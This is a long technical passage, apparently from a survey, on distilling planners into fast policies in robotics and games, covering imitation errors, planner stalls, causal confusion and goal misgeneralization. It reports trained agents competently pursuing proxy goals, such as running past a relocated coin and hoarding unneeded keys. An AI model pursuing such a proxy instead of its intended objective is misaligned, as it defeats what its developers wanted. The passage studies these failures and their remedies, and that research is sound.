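The proof also assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, which is a demanding assumption for a distilled policy. Even the strongest of the chess networks fell well short of Stockfish. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without this assumption, errors under the log loss can again grow with the length of the task. Better training methods reduce this growth, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it. Foster and colleagues also found that the quadratic growth can return when the expert is not deterministic, as with a planner that samples its plans at random.

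The problem is worse for robots because a joint speed can take any value in a range, so a network will nearly always be slightly off, whereas a chess network can match the planner's move exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small push fade on their own. For example, an error that grows by 10% at each step becomes nearly 14,000 times larger in 100 steps, which turns a thousandth of a millimetre into about 14 millimetres.

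A stable system can go wrong like this because the policy keeps reacting to its own errors. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Both are stable when left alone, but the behaviour that keeps one steady would destabilise the other, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings which system the policy will control. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the experts poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well will therefore destabilise one of the two. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, a network trained with squared error drifted further and further off, and doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy they tried.

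Some of the learned policies drifted much less. Diffusion models did better than the squared-error network, and better still when they committed to four or eight actions at a time, which gives a policy fewer chances to react to its own errors. Unlike the robot arm's planner, the expert here did the task in only one way, so the gain didn't come from avoiding bad averages. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also remove the problem.

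The theorem applies to a learner that can't consult the expert and doesn't know how the system responds to actions. An engineer distilling a planner can consult the planner, and has a world model that approximates how the system responds. So the result is mainly a reason not to distill a robot's policy from a fixed file of old plans when the planner that made them is still available.

### A planner against five learned policies

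*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of how well planning and learned policies work when the surroundings change. It compares a planner with five methods that learn a policy, using 23 new data sets of a dot moving around simulated rooms and mazes. The data contained movements but no rewards. The planner, PLDM, learned a JEPA world model and searched for actions whose predicted states came close to the goal. The policies also learned from the recordings, and none learned from the planner.

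One environment has two rooms joined by a door, and the dot has to reach a goal in the other room. In ordinary data, about 35% of the recorded paths pass through the door. Sobal and colleagues also made a data set of the same size, 3 million steps, in which no paths did. The last column of the table comes from a different environment, a maze with the same layout in training and testing.

| Method | How it chooses actions | Success, good data | Success, no door crossings | Success, one fixed maze |
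|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | Plans with a world model | 79.6% | 34.4% | 99% |
| GCBC | Copies recorded actions, given a goal | 86.0% | 8.4% | 97% |
| CRL | Policy trained on estimates of which goals each action can lead to | 89.3% | 14.7% | 98% |
| GCIQL | Policy trained on estimated values of actions | 93.6% | 22.0% | 100% |
| HIQL | One policy sets sub-goals and another reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% | 100% |
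| HILP | Follows directions on a learned map of distances | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With plenty of good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suspect that it gained less from skilful recordings because it used them only to learn how the world responds. When the data contained no door crossings, the success rate of simple copying fell from 86.0% to 8.4%. The planner did better but still lost more than half its successes, because its world model had also been trained without examples of the dot going through a door.

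HILP has no planner, yet its performance did not drop when the data had a gap, so planning is not the only way to cope with one. HILP learns a map on which the distance between two points reflects the number of steps between them, and its policy learns to move in any direction on that map. To cross the door, the policy continues in a direction it has already practised. The other policies had learned to reach goals on the same recorded path as the starting point, so a goal in the other room was unlike anything in their training.

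The planner and HILP also did better than the other methods with some kinds of poor data. When the recordings lasted 16 steps and the hardest trips took about 90, both could piece together a route, while the other methods failed. Both also learned from recordings of random wandering. With only a few thousand steps of data, the planner succeeded almost half the time, but HILP was one of the methods whose performance dropped most.

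HILP's advantage disappeared when the maze layout changed. Sobal and colleagues trained all six methods on random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts, always with a million steps in total, and tested them on 40 new layouts. Only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five. In a further test, every method except the planner got worse as the number of squares that differed between a new maze and the nearest training maze rose. The fixed-maze results make it unlikely that the policies were too weak for the task.

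In a new maze, the policy's first view is already unfamiliar, before it has made any mistake. The kart, by contrast, reached unfamiliar states by drifting, and DAgger could have trained its policy on those states.

Sobal and colleagues also changed the objective. In the two rooms, they added a second dot that chased the first by the shortest path, and the first dot had to stay away from it for 100 steps. For the planner, they reversed the sign of the cost, so that it searched for actions that took it farther from the given state. For HILP, they reversed the direction on the map. They did not train either system further. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a larger distance.

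The chase resembles a devaluation test because it changes what an outcome is worth without changing the weights. The planner passed because it looks up the cost in each search. HILP adapted in part because its direction is an input that someone can reverse. Sobal and colleagues left out the other four, which can be given a place to reach but not one to avoid. This limit in their inputs does not show an attachment to reaching places.

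The experiments support planning for new layouts and new objectives, at least for a dot in a maze, and Sobal and colleagues say it's unclear whether the results carry over to physical robots. They are less informative about distillation, because a policy that had copied the planner in hundreds of mazes might do far better than one that learned from random wandering in five. Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy on the planner's output where speed matters, since planning took 13.44 seconds for a 200-step episode and GCIQL took 0.12 seconds. Labelling a million states for DAgger one at a time would take about 19 hours at the planner's speed.

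### When the planner is the one that goes wrong

All the bounds so far compare the policy with the planner, so they guarantee little if the planner is bad. A planner's search also tends to find the errors in its world model, and a small calculation shows how much this can hurt performance.

Suppose 1,000 familiar plans each have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 6.8, although that plan's true cost is still 10. Now add 1,000 unfamiliar plans with a true cost of 20, for which the model's errors have a spread of 5. The lowest prediction among these will be about 3.8, so the planner picks an unfamiliar plan with a true cost of 20. A policy that chooses only familiar actions would have a true cost of 10. Searching more plans makes the problem worse because it finds larger errors. This may be why H-JEPA's search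 did worse on Push-T than networks held close to recorded actions.

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) examined how planners that use JEPA world models fail at pushing blocks. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was while the model kept predicting progress. Stalls were just as dominant with the block shapes used in training, so distribution shift can't be the whole explanation.

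In a typical stall, the planner chose a movement that took the agent out and back without moving the block. The model had predicted that this would help. The agent then planned again from an unchanged scene, starting its search from the previous plan, and got nearly the same plan. Lee and colleagues checked the search and found no case where it had missed a simple plan that the model scored higher. The model's scores for inaction were too high. A planner that sampled new plans at random kept the agent moving, but the block still did not move in at least 90% of its failures on three main settings.

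One remedy is much like DAgger but applies to the world model instead of the policy. Lee and colleagues ran the planner, recorded the actual results of its actions, and trained the model further on those recordings. The success rate with the T-shaped block rose from 53.3% to 68.0%, and to 78.7% when the planner also kept a record of the model's errors during the current attempt. Other researchers limit the effect of model errors by predicting fewer steps ahead or by using models that estimate their own uncertainty.

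A policy distilled from a stalled planner would learn to stall too. DAgger would make the policy match the planner more closely but would not remove the stall, since the planner would label the stalled scene with the same useless movement. Engineers would have to fix the planner first, or throw out the examples in which nothing moved.

### Telling lost skill from a changed goal

Before blaming a distilled policy for a failure, it's worth running the planner from the same state. If the planner also fails, the policy may have copied it correctly. Lee and colleagues traced such planner failures to specific causes. When they coloured the block red, the perception network lost track of its angle, so no amount of planning could have turned it correctly. In one maze, the world model was accurate, but the cost function had a local minimum where every simple plan scored worse than staying put.

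If the planner succeeds where the policy failed, the fault is in the policy, but the cause could be either lost skill or a changed goal. The point where the policy departs from the planner's path can help show which. A policy that has lost skill tends to depart after a small error and perform worse as it continues. A policy with a changed goal should depart where the two goals require different actions, and it may perform well afterwards.

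Engineers can also test what a policy values by disturbing it. The copied Mario kept pressing against the wall, but there's no sign that it was trying to get anywhere except along the stage. A policy that had learned to value walls would go back to one after being moved away, and would find another route if the old one were blocked. Repetition alone could look like a preference without being one. Lee and colleagues' agent kept returning to the same spot, but starting the search from a random plan was enough to stop it idling.

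If more DAgger training in the original environment fixes the failure, the policy probably lacked skill in states it had drifted into. That training would do little to correct a proxy goal that recommends the planner's actions everywhere in that environment, because the new labels would fit both the proxy and the planner's goal. Training on labels from the new environment could fix either fault, so success there wouldn't show which one the policy had.

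A policy can have both faults at once. If it drifts into states where the planner's examples never distinguished one goal from another, it may be skilled enough to recover but then pursue the wrong goal.

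## Proxy goals learned from a planner's choices

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal without first drifting off the planner's path. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The network stays competent in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal that led to the same actions as the true goal in training. Most experiments on this use agents that learned from rewards, so their results may not apply to a policy that learned from a planner.

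### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, jumping and dodging as well as before. The reward had been correct, but in every training level, going right also led to the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain the problem.

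Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which proxy the agent had learned. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall. Its critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was there, so the actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

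In LeCun's design, the critic influences the planner's choices and the policy then learns from those choices, so the policy could learn a proxy for a plan that was already aimed at a proxy. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes a related mismatch between policy and value in AlphaZero, which does learn from a search. In a game small enough to check every position, AlphaZero played optimally, but its value output sometimes confidently predicted a loss in winning positions. This is evidence about skill rather than goals, but it shows that a system can choose good moves even when its value estimates are wrong.

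Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This looks like a learned value by the working definition, because the agent steered towards an outcome in unfamiliar mazes after that outcome had stopped being useful.

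A network can also have several goals at once. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. The study found that the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the empty corner in others.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to separate a wrong goal from lost skill mathematically. They estimated whether a path came from an agent heading for some square or from a "device" following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. One that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The method quickly requires too much computation in larger environments. The distinction still matters for planners as well as policies because,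 as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, a better world model can make an agent worse if its idea of reward is biased.

### How rare the exceptions can be

One remedy is to train on some levels where the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

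Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out what happens when the exceptions are rarer. They call the true goal R and the proxy goal R̃, and they sort levels into two kinds:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible return under R.

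In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the paper assumes it stops at one whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The paper's first theorem then follows in a few steps.

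1. On a non-distinguishing level, a policy that pursues R̃ perfectly loses nothing under R.
2. On a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α.
3. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at this policy.
4. In deployment, such a policy can lose more than C on a share β of the levels, or more than βC on average.

With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, pursuing the proxy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.45 in use. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policies are easiest for the network to learn.

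Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether this happens in three kinds of maze: one where the cheese was usually in a corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. When they sampled training levels at random from a fixed mixture, the standard method, agents in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture. For the dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe general rule, and an engineer who doesn't know the proxy can't measure α.

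### Choosing levels by regret

Their alternative is to replace the fixed mixture of training levels with minimax-regret training. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best achievable performance on a level. An adversary picks levels with high regret, and the policy learns to keep the largest regret small. If a mouse ignores cheese that isn't in the corner, mazes with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary picks them more often until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

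In theory, minimizing worst-case regret solves the problem. A policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment, however small α was.

Real adversaries are weaker. One method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. Another also makes small changes to those levels. With the cheese in the corner, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with far fewer. The best combination edited levels and used the exact highest achievable return. It worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. It could also work with none if the edits could create distinguishing levels.

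The weak point was the estimate of regret. Without an exact solution, the researchers treated the best return an agent had achieved on a level as the best possible return. In keys and chests, agents seldom did well by luck on levels with few chests, so this estimate of the best return was too low and the regret looked small. Editing levels did worse than random sampling in that environment.

A distilled policy might be easier to train this way, because its planner can supply the missing estimate. Engineers could run the planner and the policy from the same starting point and compare their costs, without waiting for the policy to succeed by chance. The comparison would be only as good as the planner, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test it. Their approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. For LeCun's agent, the intrinsic cost would have to give sensible scores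 in the situations its designers were least likely to have considered.

### Proxies that outlast a change in training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give some reason to doubt that engineers who find a proxy goal can remove it by training the policy further on better examples. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on a different object. Finally, they tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never seen together, and recorded which object each agent went to first.

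Nothing in training had determined those choices, but they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object was more popular in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape mattered more than colour. Attractions from the first stage persisted through the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to them.

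They explain this with a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. If that level is 4 and all features are treated alike, which they aren't in the full model, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. When the agent is then trained on a red diamond, red already has a value of 2, so training adds only another 2, split equally between red and diamond. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond. Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent would choose the cross 73% of the time, although its most recent training was on diamonds.

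A policy that learned first from demonstrations and then from a planner might keep its old attractions in the same way, as long as they led to the right action often enough in the new data. But Brown and Young trained their agents on rewards, using one kind of network and at most two stages. They also found that the order of the stages explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

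### Copying a symptom instead of the cause

Imitation has a version of this problem that reward training largely avoids. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would have to learn to brake for pedestrians and would drive better.

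They tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input, for example as a small number in the corner of a video game screen. The networks still predicted the expert very well on recordings left out of training. But when they acted alone, they needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without the extra information, or failed completely. The same thing had already happened in a realistic driving simulator, where a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

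*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a policy's tendency to repeat the expert's last action. Policies trained from planners may be especially likely to learn this shortcut, because many planners start each search from the previous plan, so one action usually predicts the next well.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. In simple control tasks, a few tens of trials were enough. Asking the expert about states where the subsets disagreed also worked there, and took far fewer questions than DAgger. In the Atari games, trying out the policies helped but asking the expert didn't. The researchers suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in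 for reward, so relying on planner labels alone may be risky.

The problem still occurs. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that stay stopped because stopped cars in the data usually stayed stopped, and robot policies that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Some researchers attribute such failures to drift into unfamiliar states rather than to causal confusion. Whatever the cause, each failure has needed its own fix, unless the expert is asked again, which is a general but demanding remedy.

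A car that brakes only when its own brake light is already on has lost skill rather than changed its goal, because it isn't pursuing anything. The error becomes a proxy goal when the misleading correlate is an outcome the policy can bring about, such as reaching a particular spot on the road.

### A planner that sees more than the policy

Causal confusion gets worse when the planner has information the policy lacks. If a planner brakes for a child hidden behind a parked van, the policy's training example shows only the van and the braking. The policy can't learn the real reason, so it may learn to brake for vans.

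*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies a case in which the learner has only a noisy measurement of something that affected the expert. In one example, an expert driver judges a road's grip from how the car has just behaved, while the learner sees wheel-slip readings that vary from car to car. A policy that relies on the readings can be wrong in a car with a different sensor, and more data from the original car won't correct it, because the readings did predict the expert's braking in that car.

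Their method, CausIL, aims for a more cautious policy. In each visible situation, the policy picks the action the expert would choose most often across all the road conditions in the population. This choice doesn't change when only the sensor changes, but the policy can't adapt to a slippery road. In tests on partly simulated hospital data, CausIL performed better under such changes than ordinary copying did. It needs no further contact with the expert, which is useful when the expert is a doctor whose decisions are already on file. An engineer with a planner has the simpler option of hiding from it whatever the policy can't see.

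Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, did this for simulated driving. Their expert was a hand-written planner that searched for a route and predicted collisions from the simulator's exact data. The student was a network with cameras and a laser scanner. The researchers changed the expert so that it ignored road users outside the student's view, kept larger margins and slowed down at night and in heavy rain. The expert drove no better than before, but the student's score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 with the same network and amount of data.

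One remaining failure looks much like a proxy goal. The student received its route as a series of widely spaced target points, while the expert followed a detailed path. When a target point lay in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the student became "goal-fixated" and steered hard towards it, ignoring traffic and obstacles. This happened in clear weather on open roads with little traffic, so poor perception wasn't the cause. In training, heading for the point had nearly always meant following the expert's path. The tendency had even helped the car return to the route after drifting off it.

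The evidence for a learned value is still mixed. The student was supposed to go to the target points, so it was partly giving an instruction too much weight. The network's design also contributed, because a small component near the output used the point to set the steering but not the speed. Removing this component raised the score to 40.7, mostly by preventing incoherent paths when the point was far away or oddly placed. Also giving the student the previous and next points raised the score slightly on long routes, to 42.1, and more clearly on short ones. After these changes, the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer snapped back towards the points.

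### The controller that kept postponing its arrival

A system can also fail to reach its goal because the training loss measured the right thing at the wrong time. *LePlanner*, from September 2026, documents such a case. Its controller plans five blocks of movement at a time. In training, the goal was a scene from one to five blocks later in the same recording. The original loss mainly scored the predicted distance to that scene at the end of the fifth block, even when the scene was only one block away.

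In use, the controller carried out one block, observed the result and planned again. Each new plan had a new fifth block, so the deadline moved later every time. On Push-T, the controller succeeded in 88% of trials when it carried out whole plans but in only 52% when it replanned after every block. Control engineers expect the opposite, since replanning gives a system more chances to correct its mistakes. Allowing two or four times as many actions made no difference.

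The researchers call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They found that the remaining distance D after each replan roughly followed

D[n+1] = cD[n] + b

With c = 0.579 and b = 0.041, the distance settles at b/(1 − c), or about 0.097, and running the controller longer does not change it. The controller approached the goal but stopped getting closer just outside the area that counted as success.

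Their solution, the arrival-and-hold loss, scores the distance at the block q from which the goal really came, then adds a smaller penalty for leaving afterwards:

L = d[q] + 0.5 × (average of d[q+1] to d[5])

The controller never receives q as an input, so it has to infer from the scene how soon it can arrive. The table compares two plans for a goal one block away.

| Plan | Distance after blocks 1 to 5 | Final distance only | Arrival-and-hold loss |
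|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.1056 |
| Arrives at once and stays | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.0221 |

With the new loss, the distance settled at about 0.039, and success with constant replanning rose from 52% to 94%. The 94% comes from the main results and uses the same 50 trials as the 52%. The 98% in the paper's abstract is a favourable result picked from eleven random sets of trials, which averaged 94.5%. Further tests showed that scoring arrival at the right block accounted for all of the improvement in success. The penalty for leaving reduced drift but had no clear effect on success.

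The original controller may not have valued being late, although its weights did contain a tendency to defer arrival, even when the goal was one block away. It never steered away from the goal, and it usually got there when it carried out a whole plan. A search planner with no trained policy showed a similar pattern, succeeding 34% of the time when it replanned after every block and 90% of the time when it carried out whole plans. The search planner can't have stored a preference for lateness in policy weights, since it had none, but *LePlanner* doesn't establish that the two systems failed for the same reason.

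A badly chosen loss better explains the postponing controller's behaviour. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish between an objective that fails to express what the developers want and a model that fails to satisfy the objective it was trained on. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward and learned the wrong goal from limited data. The controller did what its loss rewarded, but that loss didn't suit the way the controller would be used. The chess network dawdled in won positions for a similar reason. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on scores that didn't favour a faster win.

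This should worry anyone who relies on a fixed objective. The fault lay in how the training loss used the measure of distance to the goal. Nobody had tampered with the measure itself, and the repair left it unchanged. Even a perfect intrinsic cost can shape a fast policy only through a loss like this.

### Whether a planner's labels help

Labels from a planner have an advantage over rewards because they show the right action in every labeled state, including states the policy would never have reached by itself. An agent that learns from rewards has to find the coin by accident before it can learn anything from the reward, and on levels with few chests it may hardly ever succeed. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies instead of the true goal partly because a proxy often gives more frequent feedback, and labels at every step should weaken that tendency.

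Training on a planner's moves can also give weaker evidence against a proxy goal than training on reward. In a hypothetical version of CoinRun, the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. Each level takes 100 steps, and when the coin is moved, the planner's moves differ from "keep going right" on only 10 of them. An agent trained on reward that ignores the coin loses about 1% of the available reward, while a policy trained to copy the planner can ignore the coin and mismatch only 0.1% of the planner's moves. Losses that penalise confident mistakes more heavily would narrow this gap, as would giving extra weight to the steps where the two goals call for different moves.

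If α is zero, perfect labels don't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training, a method that guarantees only good training performance may still produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective. The planner's labels would be correct for both objectives, just as the corridor robots made the same choices for different reasons.

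Imitation also adds the risk of causal confusion. A copy trained only on the planner's drives may learn to wait for its brake light to come on before braking, and nothing in its training penalizes the mistake. An agent that learned from rewards while driving would soon lose reward for it. DAgger corrects some of this, provided that the copy can perceive what the planner was reacting to.

A planner's labels probably reduce the risk when engineers use the planner on situations where the proxy and the true goal disagree. Such examples are easy to label because the planner can handle imagined scenes as well as real ones, but a person or a search procedure still has to find them. Labels from the planner's routine operation offer much less protection.

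Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this on a policy distilled from a planner. The goal-fixated driving student comes closest, but Nguyen and colleagues were trying to improve its driving and didn't compare it with a student trained on rewards. A proper test could use CoinRun. Researchers would write a planner that always heads for the coin, distil it into one network and train an identical network on rewards, using the same levels for both. They would then raise the share of levels with a misplaced coin from zero and record the share at which each network started heading for the coin.

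## How the fast policy influences the planner

Most working planners depend partly on the policy. They may start from a plan the policy drafted, use its probabilities to decide which options to examine, or rely on a critic that learned from its behaviour. In each case, a mistake or a learned value in the policy's weights can affect what the agent does in Mode-2 as well as in Mode-1. This influence is missing from the argument for safety by design, in which the planner searches with a world model and scores the results against the fixed objective, and the policy only copies its choices.

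### The starting plan

TD-MPC2, the system that Bootstrapped MPC builds on, considers 512 candidate plans at a time, 24 of which come from its policy. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) relies much more on the policy. Its planner takes five candidate plans, all from the policy, improves each with a single gradient step and carries out the first action of the best one. It makes 15 predictions with the world model per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner.

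Spieler and Behnke's planner scored 531 on Humanoid Run, in which a simulated human figure with 24 controls can score up to 1,000 for running. The policy alone scored 458, and picking the best of its five plans without the gradient step scored 496. When they replaced the policy's plans with 512 random ones and allowed five gradient steps, the score fell to 7. The same change lowered the score from 596 to 554 on Acrobot Swingup, which has only one control. The planner therefore depended more on the policy in the task where search was harder.

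A gradient step changes a plan only a little, so if all five drafts send the delivery robot down the right-hand corridor, small adjustments won't produce a plan that goes left. The planner still scores every draft against the true objective, including the penalty for disturbing people, but if every draft runs into someone, it can only pick the one with the best score.

A wider search depends less on its starting point. Wang and colleagues, who developed Bootstrapped MPC, gave TD-MPC2's planner a better policy to draw candidates from and left the critic unchanged. The planner did no better on Humanoid Run or Dog Run, a similar task with a simulated dog, perhaps because it had so many other candidates to choose from.

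### Which options the search examines

AlphaZero uses its policy at every step of the search. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that played move a in position s, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the move, called its prior. N(s) and N(s,a) count simulations of the position and of the move, as in the Hex loss. The second term is therefore large for moves with a high prior and few simulations. C(s) is 1.25 + log((1 + N(s) + 19,652)/19,652), which starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with N(s). *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) gives these constants for MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own world model.

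Suppose a position has two moves. The policy gives a quiet move 99% and a sacrifice 1%. Every simulation of the quiet move returns 0.2 and every simulation of the sacrifice would return 0.8, so the sacrifice is much better. Untried moves start with a Q of 0, as in the pseudocode in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020). After 100 simulations, all of the quiet move, the scores are

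- quiet move: 0.2 + 1.255 × 0.99 × 10/101 = 0.323
- sacrifice: 0 + 1.255 × 0.01 × 10/1 = 0.126

The sacrifice's score rises as long as the search doesn't try it, and exceeds the quiet move's score after 422 simulations. A search limited to 400 simulations therefore never tries the sacrifice. If the sacrifice's prior were 0.1% instead of 1%, the search would need about 14,300 simulations before trying it.

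The search can also find the better move too late for the program to play it. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per search in training, and in matches it plays the move with the most visits. In this example, the sacrifice gets every simulation from the 423rd onwards but ends with 378 visits, against 422 for the quiet move. The program would play the quiet move even though its search rates the sacrifice far higher. The search would need 845 simulations for the sacrifice to have more visits.

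During training, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position. If the noise raised the sacrifice's prior to 5%, the search would try it after 39 simulations. The noise isn't added to positions deeper in the search, so it doesn't help the search find a sacrifice that only becomes possible two moves later. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) notes that this kind of search eventually converges to the best play, so none of this would matter with unlimited simulations, but a robot carrying a hot pan has to act sooner.

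### A critic that learned from the policy

TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and uses its critic to estimate the value of everything after that. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, the total is worth 100. The first three steps contribute 2.97 of that, and the critic's estimate contributes the other 97.03. Only differences between plans affect the choice, so these figures overstate the critic's influence when all the plans end in similar states. When the plans end in different states, the critic, which is a trained network, largely determines the choice. Byrnes worried that a planner would seek out the critic's errors, and many of those errors come from the policy.

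TD-MPC2's critic learns to predict future rewards on the assumption that the policy is choosing the actions. It therefore estimates the rewards that would follow if the policy took over from the planner after the third step. This does little harm when the policy is nearly as good as the planner. Wang and colleagues found that it was on an easy task, Walker Run, but on Humanoid Run and Dog Run the policy struggled to improve while the planner did well. Spieler and Behnke later measured the gap between policy and planner in both systems.

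| Task | TD-MPC2, planning | TD-MPC2, policy alone | Bootstrapped MPC, planning | Bootstrapped MPC, policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Run | 344 | 65 | 528 | 458 |
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The gap on Humanoid Run is not in doubt, but TD-MPC2's gap on Dog Run is uncertain because its planning score there varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 228).

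Bootstrapped MPC narrows the gap by training the policy to imitate the planner. Using the better policy to propose candidate plans made no difference to the planner, but the planner improved when Wang and colleagues also used the policy to train the critic. So on these tasks, the policy influenced the planner mainly through the critic. Imitation doesn't close the gap on every task, though. On HumanoidBench, a harder set of tasks for a simulated robot with two dexterous hands, Spieler and Behnke found that Bootstrapped MPC scored 403 on stairs with planning and 208 without.

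LeCun's critic would learn from the intrinsic costs stored in memory, and those depend on which mode was acting. Suppose the kitchen robot does most of its work in Mode-1, and its policy often spills the pan on the stairs. The critic learns to predict a high cost at the top of the stairs. The planner then avoids the stairs, although it could have carried the pan down safely.

### Policy mismatch

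A critic can also greatly overestimate returns. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's estimates with the returns its policy achieved. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid.

Lin and colleagues trace the error to what they call policy mismatch. The planner chooses the actions, so the training data shows the results of the planner's choices. But the critic has to judge the policy's choices, which the agent may never carry out. If the critic overrates one that is never carried out, the agent has no data to correct the mistake. In their example, a small world has two end points, and the critic overrates one of them. An agent that starts on the left looks one step ahead, goes to the good end point every time and never discovers the mistake. When it starts on the right, the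 mistake sends it to the wrong end point. An agent with no planner would have gone straight to the overrated end point and learned its true value.

They also prove an upper bound on the gap between planner and policy, and argue from it that errors accumulate from one round of training to the next. But they acknowledge that the bound is very loose. With a three-step horizon and the 1% discount used above, it allows the gap to grow more than sixtyfold per round. The measured overestimates are better evidence that errors accumulate.

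Their remedy adds a term to the policy's training loss that penalises actions the planner would have been unlikely to choose. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it more than doubled the average score on HumanoidBench. Simply copying the planner's actions worked almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it.

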